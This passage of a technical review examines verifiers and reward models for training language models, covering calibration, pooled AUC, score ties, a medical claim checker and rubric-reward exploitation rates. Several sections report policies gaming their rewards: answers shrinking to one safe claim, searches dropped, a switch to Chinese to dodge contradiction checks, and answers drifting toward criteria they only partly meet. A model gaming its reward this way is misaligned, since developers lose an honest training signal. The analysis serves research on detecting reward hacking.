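One plausible cause of unevenly stretched scores is the mix of successes and failures in the verifier's training data, because a verifier trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure. Shum and colleagues varied this mix while keeping the amount of data fixed. When they changed it from two successes per failure to eight failures per success, the calibration error on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts rose from 0.121 to 0.541. AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738, and best-of-32 success from 71.0% to 70.6%.

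In the simplest case, the verifier learns the same evidence from both mixes, but the second makes its odds of success 16 times lower. Suppose four attempts at a task have a 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% chance of being right:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Their advantages | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| Scores with odds 16 times lower | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
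| Their advantages | +1.64 | −0.02 | −0.74 | −0.88 |

The order is the same, so AUC and best-of-N selection don't change. But the second attempt, which is probably right, no longer gets a positive advantage, so calibration does affect training here. A developer could avoid this particular error by using the log-odds as the reward, since dividing all the odds by 16 shifts every log-odds value by the same amount.

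Calibration also matters when the score is only one part of the reward. Shum and colleagues' combined reward is 1 plus the score if the patch passes the tests, the score alone if it fails, and the score minus 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish. Adding the same amount to every score still cancels out, but spreading the scores further apart makes them count more relative to the tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that research on coding agents commonly adds rewards with fixed weights and rarely reports putting them on a comparable scale first.

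### Pooled scores and single tasks

Best-of-N selection and GRPO compare attempts at the same task. But Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all 16,000 attempts together, so most of the comparisons are between attempts at different tasks. A verifier can do well on those just by giving higher scores to attempts at easier tasks.

Suppose the two groups of 50 in the earlier example are attempts at two tasks, one easy and one hard. Scores of 0.9 for the easy task and 0.1 for the hard one still give an AUC of 0.90 and perfect calibration. But all attempts at the same task have the same score, so best-of-N selection is random and GRPO gets no training signal.

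Something like this may explain why two verifiers with similar AUCs differed so much at selection in Shum and colleagues' comparison. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-RM had an AUC of 0.783 and an earlier verifier, from the SWE-Gym project, had 0.776. Selecting attempts with SWE-RM gave a success rate of 62.0%. Selecting with the SWE-Gym verifier gave 51.2%, slightly below the policy's ordinary success rate of 51.6%. The gap may also be due to the SWE-Gym verifier's limit of 32,000 tokens. In a test of different length limits, only 12.5% of attempts fit within 32,000 tokens, while all of them fit within SWE-RM's limit of 256,000. Either way, AUC is a poor guide here to how well a verifier selects.

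A better measure for training would be AUC within each task, averaged over the tasks that have both successful and failed attempts. Shum and colleagues come closer to this by charting the two early verifiers' scores on eight random tasks. The mixed-data verifier's scores consistently separate successes from failures, while the single-source verifier's scores for the two overlap. Eight tasks are too few to measure the size of the difference, but they make it more likely that the gap in AUC reflects a real difference within tasks.

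### Whether the experiment isolates calibration

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the two early verifiers differ in AUC and three aspects of their training data as well as in calibration error. The gap in AUC is also unusually large, about twice the range (0.727 to 0.774) across the 15 training mixes that Shum and colleagues later compared on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts. Poor discrimination alone could therefore explain the collapse.

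The verifier that SWE-RM calls poorly calibrated has the same problem. It was trained on only 5,000 attempts and had a lower AUC as well as a higher calibration error, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of poor calibration.

Two of their later verifiers would have made a much cleaner comparison:

| Training data | AUC | ECE | Best-of-32 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.765 | 0.107 | 71.4% |
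| The same plus SWE-Gym | 0.766 | 0.033 | 71.8% |

These two verifiers differ threefold in calibration error but hardly at all in AUC or selection. If calibration matters as much as Shum and colleagues think, training with each should produce clearly different policies, but they report no such runs. Another test would be to recalibrate the unstable single-source verifier's scores with a curve that preserves their order. Its AUC would stay the same, so any improvement in training would be due to calibration.

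Calibration error can also vary a lot with the policy whose attempts are being scored. Two verifiers built with the same recipe, each trained on attempts from the policy it was tested on, had errors of 0.148 on Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.067 on Qwen3-Coder-Max. The calibration figures for the two early verifiers come from attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which isn't the policy that Shum and colleagues trained. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* lists calibration drift among the recurring failures of learned rewards and recommends checking those rewards by running the code.

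None of this makes calibration unimportant. It has its clearest use where a program acts on a single score.

### When both answers are wrong

If every candidate answer is wrong, ranking them doesn't help, and a verifier has to recognise that none is good enough. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained an "explanatory verifier" to do this in *Calibrated Reasoning*. It is a version of Qwen3-8B that reads a problem and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and rates each answer from 0 to 10.

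The SWE-RM paper reports how accuracy on held-out pairs changed during training, separately for pairs with two, one or no right answers. Before training, the model rated nearly every answer highly, so it did well on pairs with two right answers and badly on pairs with two wrong ones. Accuracy improved in all three categories during training.

The reward for each answer is a logarithmic score. If $v$ is the rating and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

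$$R = c\log \hat p + (1-c)\log(1-\hat p), \qquad \hat p = 0.1 + 0.08\,v.$$

The verifier loses 2.30 points for rating a wrong answer 10, 0.69 for rating it 5, and 0.11 for rating it 0. Its average reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals the answer's true chance of being right. Because $\hat p$ only ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the verifier has to exaggerate its ratings slightly to achieve this. It should give 8.75 to an answer with an 80% chance of being right, and 10 to one with a 90% chance. Garg and colleagues chose this reward because squared error, the basis of the Brier score, often pushed ratings to the extremes in their training. In theory, squared error also rewards accurate probabilities, so the problem must lie in how the model learns.

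Before training, most ratings were 10, and about half of the answers were right at every rating. After training, the ratings were more spread out and followed the observed success rates much more closely. This result comes from a chart, with no calibration error or AUC, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better discrimination.

Garg and colleagues then used the verifier to decide when to stop generating answers. A policy writes two answers, and writes more only if the verifier judges both to be incorrect. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-32B reached 77% accuracy this way, with three-quarters of the tokens needed for majority voting. A verifier that rated every answer two points too high would make the policy stop too soon.

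Rewarding calibration can also weaken discrimination. When Garg and colleagues added coding problems, the ratings gathered around 5, the safest choice for a verifier that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In response, they doubled the length limit and removed the hardest problems, among other changes. The medical claim checker discussed later had a more serious loss of discrimination during training.

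### Coarse scores and ties

A verifier can also lose information when it turns its judgement into a number. Suppose a language model rates attempts from 1 to 5. For one attempt, it gives a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 5 and 0.1 to a rating of 4. For another, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the score is the most likely rating, both attempts get a 5 and tie. If the score is the average rating weighted by probability, they get 4.9 and 4.6, which preserves the difference.

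*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighted average as the score and tests it on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve through the command line. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each attempt once, ordinary ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while weighted averages never tied.

In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. Two attempts both looked successful, but one had checked its result against an altered copy of the database and failed the hidden test. Gemini compared them 100 times:

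| Score | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The weighted average ranks the pair correctly far more often, but it is also wrong in some cases where the coarse rating produced a tie. If a coin toss settled each tie, the coarse rating would be right 56 times, so the finer scores still contain information about this pair.

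That advantage doesn't appear in all of Kwok and colleagues' results. GPT-5.5's probabilities aren't available, so they had it write an analysis and give ratings from 1 to 10, then passed the analysis to Gemini to get weighted averages. They counted a comparison as correct only if the successful attempt scored strictly higher, so ties counted as errors. The fourth column of this table counts each tie as half correct, as AUC does.

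| Evaluations averaged | GPT-5.5 ratings: correct | Ties | Correct, with ties as half | Weighted averages: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The weighted averages lose their whole advantage. On these tasks, they seem to have broken the ties no better than chance. The comparison isn't quite fair to the method, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weaker model, supplies the final scores.

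Kwok and colleagues describe finer scores as better calibrated, but their main evidence is about how well the scores separate right attempts from wrong ones. They divide the average gap between the scores of right and wrong attempts by the gap's standard deviation. This ratio rises from 0.775 to 0.799 as the number of rating levels increases, which is a small gain in discrimination. A robotics test comes closer to measuring calibration because it compares scores with human ratings. The average distance between them fell from 1.11 to 0.72 with weighted averages and repeated evaluation.

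Finer scores have another use in GRPO, where a group in which every answer is wrong normally gives the policy nothing to learn from. Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and added a score for reasoning quality to the usual rewards for correctness and format. Unlike Shum and colleagues, they normalised this score within each group before adding it, so a wider spread in the verifier's scores couldn't change the balance between the rewards. Averaged over three runs, the policy needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

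## A medical claim checker whose scores stopped distinguishing answers

A verifier can lose much more information than Kwok and colleagues' coarse ratings did. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of signal collapse during the training of a model to answer medical questions. With a verifier that approved far more claims, the model began to write very short answers, stopped searching for evidence and eventually switched to Chinese.

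### The reward and the four checkers

The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For a question such as whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, it can search PubMed abstracts, textbooks and clinical reference articles, and each search returns five passages. When it answers, a verifier (Ji and colleagues call it a checker) splits the answer into claims and labels each one as supported, neutral or contradicted by the passages. The reward is

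$$R = r_{\text{base}} \cdot (1 + \phi) + P_{\text{format}}.$$

The faithfulness term $\phi$ is an average over the claims. A supported claim scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, and each score is multiplied by the checker's confidence. The base reward doubles if every claim is supported with full confidence and stays the same if every claim is neutral. The format penalty is −0.5 for an answer without the required tags and −0.3 for one shorter than 50 characters.

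Ji and colleagues multiply the terms so that well-supported claims can't make up for a wrong answer. But the base reward measures more than correctness. It weights an exact match with the reference answer at 58%, word overlap with it at 25%, and length at 17%. Answers of 80 characters or more get full marks for length. Exact matches must be rare, because the policy typically writes 200 to 400 characters and the references run to more than 500. Without an exact match, an answer with a typical overlap of 0.2 gets 0.05 for its words and 0.17 for its length. An answer with no overlap but fully supported claims would score 0.33, more than the 0.27 for an answer with twice the usual overlap and only neutral claims.

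The four checkers differ in how they split answers and how they label claims:

| Checker | Splitting | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | By sentence | Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, from the probabilities it gives to the labels |
| Classifier | By sentence | PubMedBERT, a much smaller model trained on 11,232 labelled pairs of clinical sentences |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini | Meditron-3-8B, in the same way |
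| GPT | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that penalises neutral verdicts |

Ji and colleagues trained a policy with each checker and tested it on 1,479 questions from four collections.

### A checker that labels nearly everything neutral

The likelihood checker labelled 97% to 99% of claims neutral and none supported, so its faithfulness term was almost always zero. Only the checker's contribution to the gradient disappeared, although Ji and colleagues describe the result as a zero gradient. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one question, all with correct tags and more than 80 characters long. In two, half the claims are supported and the rest are neutral. In the other two, a third of the claims are contradicted and the rest are neutral.

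| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claims | Half supported | A third contradicted | Half supported | A third contradicted |
| Reward with a perfect checker | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Advantage | +1.40 | −0.79 | +0.48 | −1.09 |
| Reward with a collapsed checker | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Advantage | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

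With the collapsed checker, the policy still learns to resemble the reference answers, but training favours answer 2, which contains contradicted claims, as strongly as answer 1. The average reward can keep rising from overlap, length and tags alone, so the failure doesn't show up in the reward curve.

Neutral might have been the right label if the answers had gone beyond the evidence. To find out, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini evaluate the answers of the policy trained with the likelihood checker, and it labeled 80.1% of the claims as supported. The exact figure is doubtful, because this evaluator is the same GPT checker that they used for training, and its prompt discourages neutral verdicts. GPT models can also disagree badly on this task. In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the same label to 96.2% of claims for questions from research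 abstracts, but to only 32.1% for questions from MedRedQA, a collection of health questions from Reddit that is part of the policy's training data. Still, such disagreement hardly explains a gap between 80% and zero.

### Scoring method or missing evidence

Ji and colleagues then ran the classifier on the same pairs of claims and evidence. They report that it judged 54.0% of the claims to be supported, and conclude that scoring by likelihood caused the problem. The classifier's result suggests that the passages contained enough evidence to judge the claims. However, they also report 54.0% for the finished policy trained with the classifier. That policy wrote different answers, so the comparison may be less direct than they describe.

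They also repaired the likelihood checker step by step:

| Checker | Claims supported |
|---|---|
| Original | 0% |
| Evidence limit raised from 256 to 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini also splits the answer into claims | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini also labels the claims | 65.6% to 77.5% |

Replacing the scoring method added at least 28 points, and raising the evidence limit added nearly 36 without any change to the scoring. The old limit had cut the retrieved passages to one or two sentences, and neutral is often the correct label for a claim compared with so little text. The table therefore suggests that truncated evidence and likelihood scoring both contributed to the problem. This is uncertain, because in a training run mentioned in an appendix, the checker still labelled no claims as supported despite the longer limit.

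Ji and colleagues argue that Meditron is a capable model, since a fine-tuned version of it reached 81.2% accuracy in *MedRAGChecker*. But that version's F1 score, which combines how often a label is right when the model uses it with how many of the true cases it finds, was 92.9 for neutral claims, 46.3 for supported ones and 23.4 for contradicted ones. The overall accuracy can only be so high because most of the test claims were neutral. The model was poor at identifying supported and contradicted claims, the two labels that affect the reward. This weakness was visible on the fixed test set only when the results were split by label.

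### Short answers, no searches, then Chinese

The GPT checker had the opposite profile, with 86.1% of claims supported. Its policy learned to keep the faithfulness term high by making fewer claims. One answer to the psoriasis question is 85 characters long and contains a single claim, which the checker supports, so $\phi$ can reach 1. A fuller answer with four supported claims and one contradicted claim gets at most $(4 - 1.5)/5 = 0.5$. The short answer also earns full marks for length.

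Ji and colleagues added a countermeasure for each shortcut and found another one:

| Training set-up | What the policy did | Measure that revealed it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT checker alone | Answers shrank from 394 to 130 characters on average | Answer length | Format penalty |
| With the penalty | 98% of answers involved no search | Number of searches | A bonus of 0.1 for searching |
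| With the bonus | Answers, which had recovered to 216 characters, shrank again to 141 | Answer length | Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by question difficulty |
| With the limits | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese | Language of the answers | An instruction to answer in English |

The support rate alone would not have revealed any of these problems. It is the share of claims made that are supported, so a policy can reach 100% by making one safe claim per answer. The rate is also the same whether the policy found its facts in the passages or remembered them.

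Ji and colleagues think the policy switched to Chinese because the checker, which has an English prompt, found fewer contradictions in Chinese text, while the reward for word overlap stayed about the same. It is hard to believe that the overlap reward held steady, since Chinese answers share few words with English references. The length reward explains the switch better. An answer that gives up a typical overlap loses about 0.05 but keeps the 0.17 for its length. Avoiding one contradicted claim among five raises the reward by about twice the amount lost on overlap.

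The training curves show that all three shortcuts emerged with the GPT checker even without countermeasures, which complicates the account of each countermeasure exposing the next shortcut. In that run, the checker's reward levelled off around step 50, answer length fell around step 60, searches declined around step 110, and non-English text appeared around step 140. The classifier's run showed none of these changes, but its policy made no searches at all on MEDIQA, a fifth test set of 85 questions that Ji and colleagues leave out of their averages. Avoiding searches therefore isn't limited to policies trained with strong checkers.

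### Whether a moderate signal is best

Ji and colleagues conclude from these results that a moderate signal, such as the classifier's, trains better policies than a strong one. Their main measure is BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how close an answer is in meaning to a doctor's reference answer.

| Policy | BERTScore | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.538 | 0.191 |
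| Trained with the collapsed likelihood checker | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Trained with the classifier | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| Trained with the GPT checker | 0.591 | 0.184 |
| Trained with the GPT checker and all safeguards | 0.601 | 0.203 |

Three of the four trained policies score within 0.002 of each other. Each result comes from one training run, and Ji and colleagues accept that even the 0.009 gap between the classifier and the GPT checker could be noise. Their other figures suggest it could easily be, since they report a BERTScore of 0.582 in one table and 0.565 in another for Qwen3-4B trained with the GPT checker.

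In the classifier's favour, its policy beat the GPT checker's on all four collections, and its lead is larger in word overlap than in BERTScore. The averages also give a collection of 87 questions the same weight as one of 674. Weighting every question equally increases the classifier's lead over the collapsed checker from 0.001 to 0.007.

But the advantage depends on how heavily the faithfulness term counts. Ji and colleagues multiplied it by different weights (the runs above use a weight of 1):

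| Weight | Classifier | GPT checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.584 |

They had predicted that the classifier's results would hold up across weights and that the GPT checker's would get worse as the weight rose. Neither prediction was correct, and the GPT checker did better at both of the other weights. Either results vary by several hundredths from run to run, which would make a gap of 0.009 meaningless, or the classifier works well only at a carefully chosen weight.

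Other policies don't support the claim either. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.597 with the collapsed checker, 0.521 with the classifier and 0.437 with the GPT checker, which left half of its answers without valid tags. Qwen3-4B scored 0.594 with the collapsed checker and 0.591 with the classifier. The GPT checker (without the full safeguards) produced the lowest score of the three for every policy, which is reasonable evidence that it did harm. The evidence that the classifier helped is much weaker, because the collapsed checker contributed almost nothing and still matched or beat it every time.

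Most of the improvement seems to have come without any useful checking. The policy trained with the classifier gained 0.062 over the untrained model. Training without a checker reached 0.558, about a third of that gain. When the policy could see the checker's verdicts but earned no reward for them, it reached 0.576, or about 60% of the gain. Training with the collapsed checker achieved 98% of it. Ji and colleagues attribute the collapsed checker's success to its automatic checks, which push the policy to write answers in a form that a program can read. In one comparison, 98.9% of that policy's answers had valid tags, compared with 58.6% for a policy that only searched.

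The run without a faithfulness reward and the collapsed run had almost the same reward, yet their scores differ by 0.023. The runs also differ in other ways, such as their search limits, but the 0.023 difference is another reason not to conclude much from small gaps in score.

The classifier's signal may not have been moderate. Ji and colleagues treat 54.0% as the share of claims that the classifier supported, but they also write that GPT-4o-mini calculated the support rates. If GPT-4o-mini calculated the 54.0%, that figure describes the policy's answers rather than the classifier's signal, and the classifier's policy had a lower support rate than the collapsed checker's policy (80.1%). Another table gives the classifier's policy a support rate of 80.1% and a BERTScore of 0.599, the same figures that the main results give for the collapsed checker, so there may be a copying error.

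A high support rate doesn't always lead to reward hacking. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the classifier's support rate was 85.3%, close to the GPT checker's with Qwen2.5-7B, and the answers kept their format and quality. Ji and colleagues suggest that smaller models may find fewer shortcuts. A high rate can also mean that the answers are good. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for diagnoses that followed from the evidence. On heart cases, the share of evidence-supported diagnoses rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and an F1 score for correct diagnoses from 37.0 to 54.5. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that rewarding faithful reasoning in a search agent improved faithfulness and accuracy. A policy that has to name a diagnosis is less free to avoid contradictions by saying little, which may explain part of the difference.

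### Monitoring verdicts during training

The more useful lesson from this case is to track the distribution of a verifier's verdicts on outputs from the current policy. Running the likelihood checker on a few hundred answers from the untrained policy would probably have revealed the excess of neutral labels before training started, whereas measuring accuracy on a fixed test set did not reveal it. Test accuracy would also be unlikely to reveal the hacking, because the short and Chinese answers appeared only during training. However, Ji and colleagues report no test accuracy for the GPT checker.

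*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) independently supports this rule. It proves that learning is slow when the reward has low variance across the outputs a policy is likely to write, however accurate the reward model is. The training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times as long.

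They trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters three times with each of seven rewards. One reward ranked every pair correctly but squeezed the scores together, giving a variance of 0.111. It improved the policy much more slowly than a reward model with a variance of 0.630 that ranked only 66% of on-policy pairs correctly. After the first pass through the data, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for on-policy accuracy. The second correlation is negative partly because they deliberately included an accurate reward with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where a policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

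GRPO's normalisation can't undo this narrowing of the scores in the medical case, because the base reward also varies. If $\phi$ stays near zero, its effect is small compared with differences in overlap and length.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another. A check on one policy's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee the same result with another policy. This is consistent with Ji and colleagues' support rates for the classifier, which were 54.0% with one policy and 85.3% with another. They describe rates up to about 60% as moderate and rates above 75% as strong, but don't present these as thresholds.

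Counting how often a verifier gives each verdict also helps during its training. *MedRAGChecker* used GRPO to train several claim checkers to match GPT-4.1's labels. Before GRPO, on a set of claims that the team could link to a medical database, the Med-Qwen2-7B checker labelled 62.3% as supported and 20.7% as contradicted. After GRPO, it labelled 24.0% as supported, 76.0% as contradicted and none as neutral. The team kept the earlier versions of the checkers.

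As with the pooled AUC in SWE-RM, an overall distribution can look healthy even if all answers to the same question get the same verdict. A developer can therefore also record the share of GRPO groups in which $\phi$ varies, and how much it varies within them.

Detecting reward hacking requires reading the support rate alongside the number of claims per answer. If support rises while the number of claims falls, the increase may come only from the policy saying less. The number of searches and the language of the answers need to be tracked separately. In the unguarded run, the checker's reward flattened about ten steps before the answers shrank, so a sudden plateau at a high reward is a good time to read some of the outputs.

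## Rubric rewards: verifier errors and gaps in the rubric

When Ji and colleagues' medical policy switched to Chinese, the verifier may have missed contradictions in Chinese text, or the reward may have given too much weight to length. Their experiments couldn't separate a fault in the verifier from a fault in the reward's design. Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI tried to separate the two in a May 2026 study. They found both kinds of fault, and a better verifier greatly reduced only the verifier faults.

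### One rubric, several judges

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt has its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of criteria that language models wrote. The verifier reads an answer and sets $g_k$ to 1 if criterion $k$ holds and to 0 if it doesn't. If $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

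Criteria with positive weights describe what the answer should do, and those with negative weights describe what it should avoid. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 5 to advising an ambulance, 3 to naming two possible causes, and −2 to recommending an unproven remedy. An answer that names two causes and doesn't recommend the remedy earns 3 points for the causes and 2 for avoiding the remedy, so it scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 even though it omits the most important advice, to call an ambulance. The rubrics in this study have only positive weights, so the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the verifier accepts.

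The reference reward comes from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It uses the same formula, applied to verdicts on which all three models agree, and it never influences training. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The paper lists the weak verifier's false-positive rates as 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science, but these are shares of all verdicts. Judging by the panel's average rewards, the rates would be roughly 14% and 28% as shares of the criteria that the panel rejected.

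Mahmoud and colleagues aim to reveal verifier errors by comparing the training verifier with the panel, and to reveal what the rubric leaves out by comparing the panel's judgements with and without it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal that depends on neither the judge nor the rubric. That gap reflects both problems, but a developer can't tell from it which one to fix.

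### The exploitation rate

Both proxy and reference rewards can rise while the policy improves at some things and exploits the verifier at others. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at what has changed. Every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the training verifier accepts now but rejected at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

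$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t},$$

where $N_t$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak verifier in medicine, the rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Tracking the distribution of verdicts, as in the medical claim case, would show that the number of credits was rising but not whether they were deserved.

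These rates can be far higher than a verifier's overall false-positive rate. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted criteria, and the policy's answers meet 300 of them. The verifier accepts 280 of these and 70 of the 700 unmet criteria, so its false-positive rate is 10%, and 20% of its 350 credits are wrong. It had already accepted 270 of those 350 criteria at the previous checkpoint, so 80 credits are new. If 50 of the new credits are wrong, the exploitation rate is 62.5%.

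### How much could be random changes in grading

Random verifier errors alone can produce a high exploitation rate. Suppose the answers stay the same, but the verifier makes fresh random errors each time, accepting 10% of unmet criteria and rejecting 10% of met ones. Among the criteria it rejected last time, it will now accept about 63 of the 700 unmet ones and 27 of the 300 met ones. The exploitation rate is then 63 out of 90, or 70%, without any training.

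Random errors can also make the rate rise. If the policy is still learning and 60 of the 300 criteria it meets are new since the last checkpoint, the verifier newly credits about 133 criteria, 63 of them wrongly, for a rate of 47%. When learning stops, the rate rises to 70%, although the verifier has not become worse.

The reward curves show that this explanation can't account for the whole effect. With the error rates in the example, the training reward would be 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share of criteria met, so it couldn't keep rising after the policy stopped improving. But in the medical run with the weak verifier, the reference reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 at step 450, while the training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint. The verifier must therefore have wrongly accepted more criteria as training went on, or wrongly rejected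 fewer. The panel's verdicts suggest that it wrongly accepted more.

It is still unclear how much randomness in grading adds to the 39% and 65%. Grading the same answers twice with the same verifier would measure this, but Mahmoud and colleagues report no such control. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that paraphrases changed a similar rubric reward by about one point on average. Individual verdicts could still have changed often, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

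HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, provides a separate check on the medical runs. GPT-4.1, which isn't on the panel, graded the answers to 1,000 of the conversations. The untrained policy scored 0.214. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the policy trained with the weak verifier lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the loss calculated from their figures is 19%, so it kept most of its improvement. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it may miss faults that rubrics tend to leave out.

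### The panel is not ground truth

Mahmoud and colleagues call the exploitation rate conservative because a criterion counts only if all three panel models reject it. The rate is a lower bound only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. They tested the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. Macro-F1 is the average of a model's F1 scores on the criteria the experts marked as passed and on those they marked as failed.

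| Judge | Agreement with panel: medicine | Agreement with panel: science | Macro-F1 against experts: medicine | Macro-F1 against experts: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel, unanimous rejection | | | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong verifier matches the experts almost exactly as well as the panel does. When the verifier and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume the panel is right, so some of the strong verifier's "exploitation" may be panel error. The weak verifier is worse by both measures, though the difference is smaller when measured against the experts. These tests used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo with different rubrics, so they don't measure the panel's accuracy on answers from a policy that has learned to score well with a verifier.

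A policy can learn to fool stronger judges too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled the "gold" reference judge. One of these policies reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark.

Researchers can avoid the need for a panel by planting a known fault. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added 0.5 to a language model judge's rubric score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praise for itself, so they could track the original score and the bonus separately. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with the original judge, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

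Hacking appeared in six of their eight settings. On HealthBench, hacking began around step 68 when the bonus rewarded blessing phrases and around step 460 when it rewarded self-praise. Early in training, blessing phrases were about equally common in good and bad answers, but self-praise was more common in bad ones, so ordinary learning discouraged it at first. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that the outcome depends on which answers a trigger phrase usually appears in. The method can date the start of hacking precisely, but only for the planted fault, because the original judge's own errors remain in its score.

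### Three kinds of verifier error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described each fault in one sentence, and the team grouped these descriptions into three kinds. The examples below pair invented answers with a real criterion, which requires an answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

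| Error | Share | An answer that the verifier wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction: the answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume grows more than red cell mass." |
| Implicit content: the verifier infers what the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy." |
| Imprecise matching: the answer is only related to the criterion | 29.4% | "Pregnancy affects the blood in many ways." |

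In the largest subtype, at 32.9% of all cases, verifiers accept an answer that has only one of several required elements. The grading instructions explicitly prohibited this.

The mix of these errors barely changed during training and was similar in both subjects and with both verifiers, although the weak verifier made about seven times as many. This fits a policy whose answers touch on more and more topics without quite meeting the criteria. It doesn't look like the policy found a single trick, such as the "python" trigger in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

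The categories are not very distinct, however. An answer that gives a recommendation without the required reason could count as partial satisfaction, but the scheme classifies it as implicit content. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted the descriptions, and the paper reports no human check of the sorting. Some of the stability could therefore come from using the same models and broad categories throughout.

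### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading with the panel takes at least three calls to frontier models for every answer at every checkpoint, which is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which asks how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric. It works as follows:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and generate ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
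2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer when it sees the rubric, $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$.
3. Do the same for the same answers when the policy sees only the prompt, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Average the difference over all the answers.

With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each,

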